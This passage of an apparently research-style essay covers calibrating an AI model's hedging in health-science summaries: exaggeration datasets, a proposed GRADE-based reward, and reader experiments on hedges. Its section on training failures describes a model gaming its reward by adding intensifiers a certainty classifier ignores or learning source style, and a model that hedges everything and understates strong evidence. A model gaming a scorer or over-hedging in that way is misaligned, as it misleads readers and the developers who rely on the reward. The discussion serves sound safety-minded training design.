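Some datasets on science reporting label understatement as well as exaggeration. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) paired 663 sentences from press releases with the matching sentences from abstracts. The press release exaggerated the abstract's claim in 144 pairs, downplayed it in 113 and matched it in 406. Labeling every pair as a match would give an average F1 score of about 25 out of 100 across the three labels. Programs that predicted the labels directly scored at most 47, while programs that rated the strength of each sentence separately and then compared the ratings reached 61.

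This favours rating the wording and its reference point separately, though the comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers had defined exaggeration as a difference in claim strength, and the programs that rated sentences separately had far more training data.

The 800 pairs that Wührl and colleagues collected have labels for more dimensions, including causality, certainty and generality. Fine-tuned models had average F1 scores of 0.57 for causality, 0.59 for certainty and 0.47 for generality, out of 1. When the researchers compared the human raters with one another in the same way, the scores were lower, at 0.35 to 0.42. The models had an easier task, because they chose from fewer categories for causality and certainty and were scored against a combined set of ratings. If a developer used labels this inconsistent to reward a model, training would often penalize good wording.

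*MedConclusion* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger source of text, with 5.7 million medical abstracts divided into sections. A model reads everything except the conclusion and writes its own, and a judge model compares it with the authors' conclusion. GPT-5.4's conclusions scored 73 out of 100 for similarity in meaning when GPT-5.4 mini judged them, and 84 when Gemini 3 Flash did. Nobody has labelled whether the authors' conclusions were justified, so a model trained to imitate them would also learn to overstate as the authors do.

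These four datasets compare a claim with a paper, an abstract or the authors' conclusion. None grades the study behind the claim on an ordered scale.

### A proposed training procedure

The following proposed procedure is untested. It holds the finding fixed and varies the study behind it, so a model can earn a consistently high reward only by considering how the researchers obtained the result.

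1. Writers take a finding, such as "3 per cent of one group developed the disease and 4 per cent of the other", and describe four bodies of research that could have produced it, one for each GRADE level. They leave out any conclusion and state that no other research exists. They also replace the treatment's name with a code, so that the model can't rely on what it remembers.
2. Two specialists grade each description without seeing any model's answer. If they can't agree on a level, either of their levels counts as correct.
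3. The developer fine-tunes the model on good answers at all four levels. When Bi and colleagues left out their examples of open cases, the trained model never left a case open and overstated the evidence in 84 per cent of its answers.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers about each description. A separate program rates how strongly each answer is worded, without seeing the study.

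The reward depends on the gap between the two levels, ignoring its sign:

reward = 1 − |worded level − allowed level|

One example is coffee and kidney disease, although coffee would have a code name in training. The four bodies of research are the unadjusted cohort (level 1), the adjusted cohort (level 2), the trial of 4,000 people (level 3) and several large trials that agree (level 4). All four found rates of 3 and 4 per cent. "May reduce" is level 2 wording, so it earns 1 − |2 − 2| = 1 for the adjusted cohort and 1 − |2 − 4| = −1 for the large trials.

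| Wording | Unadjusted cohort | Adjusted cohort | One trial | Several large trials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reduces" | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| "probably reduces" | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "may reduce" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "the evidence is very uncertain" | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

A model that uses the same wording for every study earns at most 0, while one that always matches the evidence earns 1. This scoring works only if each level of evidence is equally common. In the mixture Tayebi Arasteh used for single trials, half were low and the rest were one level higher or lower, so a model could earn 0.5 by always writing "may reduce".

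A developer who thinks overstatement does more harm could double the penalty for it. Suppose a study is equally likely to deserve level 2 or level 3, based on the information the model has. With equal penalties, "may reduce" and "probably reduces" both earn 0.5 on average. With the double penalty, "may reduce" still earns 0.5 but "probably reduces" earns 0, so the model would learn to choose the weaker wording in such cases.

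The reward still needs separate ratings for scope and advice. "Was associated with" isn't on GRADE's scale, so the specialists would list it as acceptable for both cohorts. An answer that omits the finding should earn −2, because otherwise the model would score higher by omitting it than by badly mismatching its strength. The training should also include well-established claims with no study attached, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", so that the model doesn't learn to hedge whenever it has no study to read.

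When Bi and colleagues added a judge model's score for the quality of the conclusion to every reward, the model they were training closed only 17 per cent of the cases it should have closed. It closed 81 per cent when a program checked only whether the decision to close was right. In the proposed procedure, people set the evidence grade in advance and a program rates only the wording. This leaves less room for error than having a judge model score the whole answer, though the reward still depends on the program's rating.

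A few hundred findings, each with four descriptions, might be enough for a first trial, since 545 examples greatly reduced overstatement in the accident investigations.

### How the training could go wrong

**The model learns the source's style.** If the weak studies in the training data are written cautiously, the model can copy their tone and ignore their methods. A tester can detect this by making a description sound more promotional, without changing the methods, and checking whether the model's wording changes. To prevent this, writers could prepare a cautious and a promotional version of every description.

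Shortcuts like this can be very effective. In the accident investigations, some organisations usually determined a cause and others usually didn't. A rule based only on the type of source got 83.0 per cent of decisions right, averaged over cases that should close and cases that should stay open. The best trained model got 83.3 per cent. It had learned more than the shortcut, because it averaged 74 per cent within individual sources, where the rule could get only 50. But the reinforcement learning that raised its accuracy from 69 to 83 per cent also made it depend less on the key evidence, with the drop shrinking from 26 points to 16.

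A similar removal test would check whether the model's wording depends on the evidence. The tester makes two copies of the text, then deletes the sentence saying that researchers assigned participants at random from one and an equally long sentence about the clinic's location from the other. Only the first deletion should weaken the model's claim.

The model might also learn to write "reduces" whenever it sees the word "randomised". Strong wording about a trial that lost half of its participants would be a sign of this. The training data should therefore include poor trials and strong observational studies, such as the colonoscopy study with no control group.

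A model trained on graded evidence may learn to hedge everything. It then overstates less often, but it understates the best-supported findings more often. When Bi and colleagues trained a model on only a tenth of their data, it overstated the evidence in 31 per cent of its answers, slightly less often than the fully trained model. It would have seemed the better model on overstatement alone, but it was worse because it closed only 7 per cent of the cases it should have closed.

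A penalty for excess hedges works poorly here. *ClaimDiff-RL* sets a quota that allows more hedges in longer texts, but a short summary of ten weak studies may need ten hedges to be accurate, and such a quota would penalise it for them.

**The model exploits the scorer.** Its reward keeps rising, but ratings from humans or a different scoring program do not improve. Belem and colleagues found a likely loophole. When they added words such as "strongly" and "definitely" to scientific sentences, the scores from an existing certainty classifier did not change significantly, so a model trained with that classifier could add these words without losing reward.

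Wang and Yu's classifier would leave a different loophole. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.89 for the version that treats "may reduce" and "was associated with" alike, so a model could swap one for the other without losing any reward. The scorer also has to cover titles and headings, because of the implied claims that Li describes.

### Testing on new topics and grading systems

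A model could pass all these checks on familiar material without having learned to judge evidence in general. The decisive test uses topics and grading systems that were not used in training.

To test the model on new topics, the developer might train it on findings about heart and kidney disease, then test it on findings about depression and school tutoring. Each test finding would come with a strong study and a weak one, and the tester would count how often the model makes a stronger claim for the strong study. A model that hedges every claim equally would score 0.

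Igoe and colleagues found that this kind of transfer is difficult. When they trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, it kept 26 to 70 per cent of the performance of a model trained on all three, depending on the field. Its probabilities stayed well calibrated, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have held because half of the hypotheses in every field were true, so the model could stay fairly well calibrated by keeping its average estimate near 50 per cent.

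A test of wording could mislead in the same way. If every topic has equal numbers of findings at the four levels, a model can have an average gap of 0 just by reproducing that mixture, even if it hedges the wrong claims. The new topics should have a different mixture, such as 70 per cent of findings at low or very low, and the tester should report the rank correlation as well as the gap.

Testing a model on grading systems it wasn't trained on can show whether it has learned more than GRADE's rules. Probes trained on two grading systems did little better than chance on a third, which is discouraging, but this may be partly because of how researchers translate one system into another. Tayebi Arasteh counted grade C from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and prevention, as low-strength evidence, though grade C means the panel is at least moderately certain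 that the net benefit is small. "Probably has a small benefit" would be reasonable wording for a grade C, but a test that treated the grade as low-strength evidence would mark it as an overstatement.

Specialists should decide which wording each grade allows before anyone sees the model's answers. At least one grading system should come from outside medicine. Pearl's ladder, which Joshi and colleagues used to audit claims about language models, would be a demanding choice because it grades the kind of claim a method can support rather than how certain the result is.

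The trained model should also have to beat an untrained one given GRADE's rules in its prompt. Prompting did little for the small model in the accident investigations. Even when told to keep a record of its hypotheses, it overstated the evidence in 95 per cent of its answers. Larger models may need less help, since some already grade cancer papers much as experts do. If a prompt works as well on the new topics, there is little reason to train the model. If the trained model does better on new topics but fails with new grading systems, it has probably learned GRADE's conventions, which would still make it useful for summarising medical research.

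## Checking how readers take the wording

Readers may still believe too much or too little after a developer has adjusted a model until specialists agree that its wording fits the evidence. Only a test with readers can reveal this. In the headline experiments, for example, people saw little difference between "may" and "is associated with".

### How much readers believe

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The 301 participants read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They saw the model's explanation but not the probability the model assigned to its answer.

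With ordinary explanations, readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, the models had more confidence in the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, and readers did 59 to 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50. The models got only 50 to 63 per cent of the questions right because the researchers had deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. People used to better answers would naturally overestimate the models' accuracy on these questions, but that doesn't explain why they had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

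In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. Readers also found long explanations more convincing than short ones, but the extra length didn't help them spot errors. A model that adds a paragraph about how a herbal remedy might work could therefore make a weak study more persuasive without overstating anything.

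When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers' estimates were more accurate. Readers still didn't answer more exam questions correctly themselves, because they didn't know enough to replace the answers they could recognise as doubtful.

### What people do with "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) measured what people did as well as what they believed. The researchers gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the web. Most participants also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

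| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges clearly improved people's accuracy, while the gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. People with no AI were the most accurate, probably because 93 per cent of them searched the web, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw answers without hedges.

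Because the hedges were random, they couldn't show readers which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more careful in general, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test of targeted hedges. When researchers hedged only an AI collaborator's wrong statements, people accepted 34 per cent of them instead of 59 per cent, and their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedged statements were correct, and people became no better at telling correct statements from wrong ones.

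### What changes when readers learn the truth

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most screenshots included a sign of how far to trust the answer: a label reading high or low confidence, a figure of 85 or 30 per cent, icons for sources, or icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree".

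People rated answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy when the chatbot signalled high confidence and 3.62 when it signalled low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no detectable difference to trust, but right answers earned far more trust than wrong ones.

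Indicators still matter, because people need them until they learn the correct answer, and most people who ask a health question never do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for right or wrong answers. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38 per cent.

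Trust fell further after the reveal when the chatbot had signalled high confidence, and Warren and colleagues suggest erring on the side of low confidence. The fall may have been larger partly because trust started higher. The experiment also used static screenshots and didn't ask people to make a decision, so they had little reason to study the confidence indicators.

The team's eight interviews uncovered a more basic problem. Some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or based on its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, which would give a reader a reason to check it less.

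### Reading "the drug helps patients"

The broad conclusions that models add to summaries are often generics, the linguists' term for sentences such as "the drug helps patients" that don't specify which patients or how many. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how different groups interpret generics. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with "might" or "the study suggests". The readers were 192 people with at most a bachelor's degree, 240 with higher degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 50 times each.

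On one question, people and models rated how widely the conclusion applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). For generics, psychologists' ratings were about 0.3 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about 0.5 lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher. A scientist who checks a model's summary may therefore approve a sentence that the public will read more broadly than the scientist does.

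Changing to the past tense lowered the ratings by 0.36 points on average, but by about half a point more among psychologists than among laypeople. So "Statins reduced the risk" is a weak way to warn the public that a result may not apply to everyone. Naming the participants would probably work better, though Peters and colleagues didn't test that.

They also asked how best to report a significant finding. Of the people who chose an option, 64 per cent preferred "this study suggests that", 16 per cent the past tense and only 6 per cent the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time. In the ratings, however, people found hedged conclusions slightly less credible than generics. This may partly reflect the wording, because the ratings combined "might" with "the study suggests", and the comments show that many people disliked "might", including one who wrote that a researcher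 "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

### Whether to hedge less or more

People who want models to hedge less can argue that hedges are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 per cent of models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40 per cent, so anyone who took a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was right would often have been misled. Hedges also put people off correct answers. When Copilot was right, people in Kim's group with impersonal hedges got 94.8 per cent of questions right if it didn't hedge and 83.1 per cent if it did. One participant in the group with first-person hedges called the system "very non-committal" and didn't trust it.

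People often argue that readers learn to ignore hedges they see everywhere. This is plausible, but these experiments can't confirm it, because Kim's participants saw eight answers and Warren's saw one. Readers also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Ratcliff and Wicke found in 2023 that disclosing uncertainty in science news had no overall effect, but that readers who liked hearing about uncertainty trusted the scientists more when a story disclosed it.

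The case for hedging more depends on how much harm errors can do. One of Warren's wrong answers gave the starting dose of the blood pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day, when the correct figure was 100 mg. Someone who pauses to check that dose loses very little. In Kim's experiment, an impersonal hedge added about 23 seconds to the time people spent on a question and raised their accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when Copilot was wrong.

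Kim's figures allow a rough estimate of when a hedge is worthwhile. An impersonal hedge cost readers 11.7 percentage points of accuracy when the answer was right and gained them 15.2 when it was wrong. If a share *a* of the hedged answers is right, and following a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the hedge helps when

15.2 × *k* × (1 − *a*) > 11.7 × *a*

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the hedge helps as long as fewer than about 57 per cent of the hedged answers are right. If following a wrong answer is five times as harmful, the limit rises to 87 per cent. The hedged answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were right only 36 per cent of the time, so even those badly placed hedges might have done more good than harm. The estimates are imprecise and come from one set of medical questions, but they show why a single rule for all subjects would work poorly.

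High stakes don't make the evidence weaker. If a model hedged every claim that could do harm, it would write that smoking may cause lung cancer. It is better to let the evidence determine the claim and put the caution in the advice, as in "check the dose with a pharmacist before you take it". Sometimes delay does the harm, so someone with symptoms of a stroke needs to be told "call an ambulance now".

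### Stating the evidence instead of hedging

A model can also describe the evidence. "The remedy may help people sleep" expresses doubt without explaining it, while "in one study of 40 people, those who took the remedy slept better" gives the reader a reason for doubt and is about the research rather than the model. Kim's participants made a similar distinction. About 21 per cent of those who saw "I'm not sure" blamed the uncertainty on the AI's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw "There is uncertainty". The second group more often blamed it on conflicting information or a hard question.

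Plain statements about the quality of evidence affect people's judgement. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials in which 2,140 Americans saw a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. People who read that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information a quarter of a standard deviation less than people who read nothing about its quality, and they thought eye protection less effective. Some loss of trust was appropriate because the evidence was weak, though a communicator might see it as a drawback. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* presents five rules for communicators, including disclosing uncertainty and stating the quality of the evidence.

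Readers will use evidence if they can easily reach it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) found that people consistently relied on the underlying evidence to check an AI's claims, but consulted it less often when the AI also gave a plain-language explanation.

Describing a study can also mislead, because many readers won't know whether it included enough people to support the claim. Forty people are far too few to detect a small improvement in sleep, but might be plenty if a drug cured 38 of them of a disease that is almost always fatal. The description also makes the answer longer and more scientific in tone, and either could make a weak claim more convincing. One of Warren's interviewees felt that a link made it seem as if the AI had done research. None of these experiments compared a hedge directly with a description such as "one study of 40 people", so the safest choice for now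 is to use both: "The remedy may help people sleep, but the only evidence is one study of 40 people."

### A minimal reader test

The following proposed test would show whether a model's wording gives readers about the same view of the evidence that specialists get from the studies.

The tester chooses eight findings, two at each GRADE level, and replaces the treatments' names with codes. The model writes an answer about each finding. For comparison, the tester also prepares a plain version of every answer, such as "treatment K reduces the risk".

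The readers recruited to test a health assistant should be adults without medical or scientific training, because the psychologists and biomedical researchers in Peters's study read claims more narrowly than the public did. A hundred people read the model's answers and another hundred read the plain versions. If their ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, each group's average will be uncertain by about 5 points either way. Three specialists read the studies but not the answers.

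**Ask everyone the same questions.**

1. How likely is it that a large, careful new study would find the same thing, from 0 to 100?
2. How widely does the finding apply, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people)?
3. Would starting the treatment change a person's risk: yes, no or can't tell?
4. Would you act on this now, check it first or ignore it?

The first question is about how firm the evidence is, because asking whether the answer is true would not measure this. Each answer should also include a link to the study, so that the tester can record who opens it. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on how people check AI answers, could also follow links or search the web. Clicks are more trustworthy than what people say they did, since about two-thirds of Kim's participants said they had relied on the linked sources but only about a third clicked on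 any. Nobody should learn whether an answer was right until the end.

**Compare readers with specialists.** A reasonable standard for a match is that the readers' average on the first question falls within 10 points of the specialists' at every level of evidence, and within half a point on the second. On the third, most readers should choose "can't tell" wherever the specialists do. The fourth has no correct answer, but more people should want to check when the evidence is weak. These invented results are for the first question:

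| Evidence | Specialists | Readers of model A | Readers of a model that hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| Low | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| Moderate | 70 | 72 | 50 |
| High | 90 | 86 | 50 |

Model A passes at the moderate and high evidence levels but fails at the two weaker ones. Its developer should change only how it words weak findings. The model that hedges everything passes only at the low level, where the one phrase it uses happens to fit. If model A's readers had given the plain versions the same ratings, its careful wording would have had no effect on them.

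Small changes of phrase are worth testing too. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 per cent of the time and on those beginning "I'm pretty confident it's" 84 per cent of the time, though a developer might easily have treated the two phrases as interchangeable. All the percentages in the paper's list are multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses.
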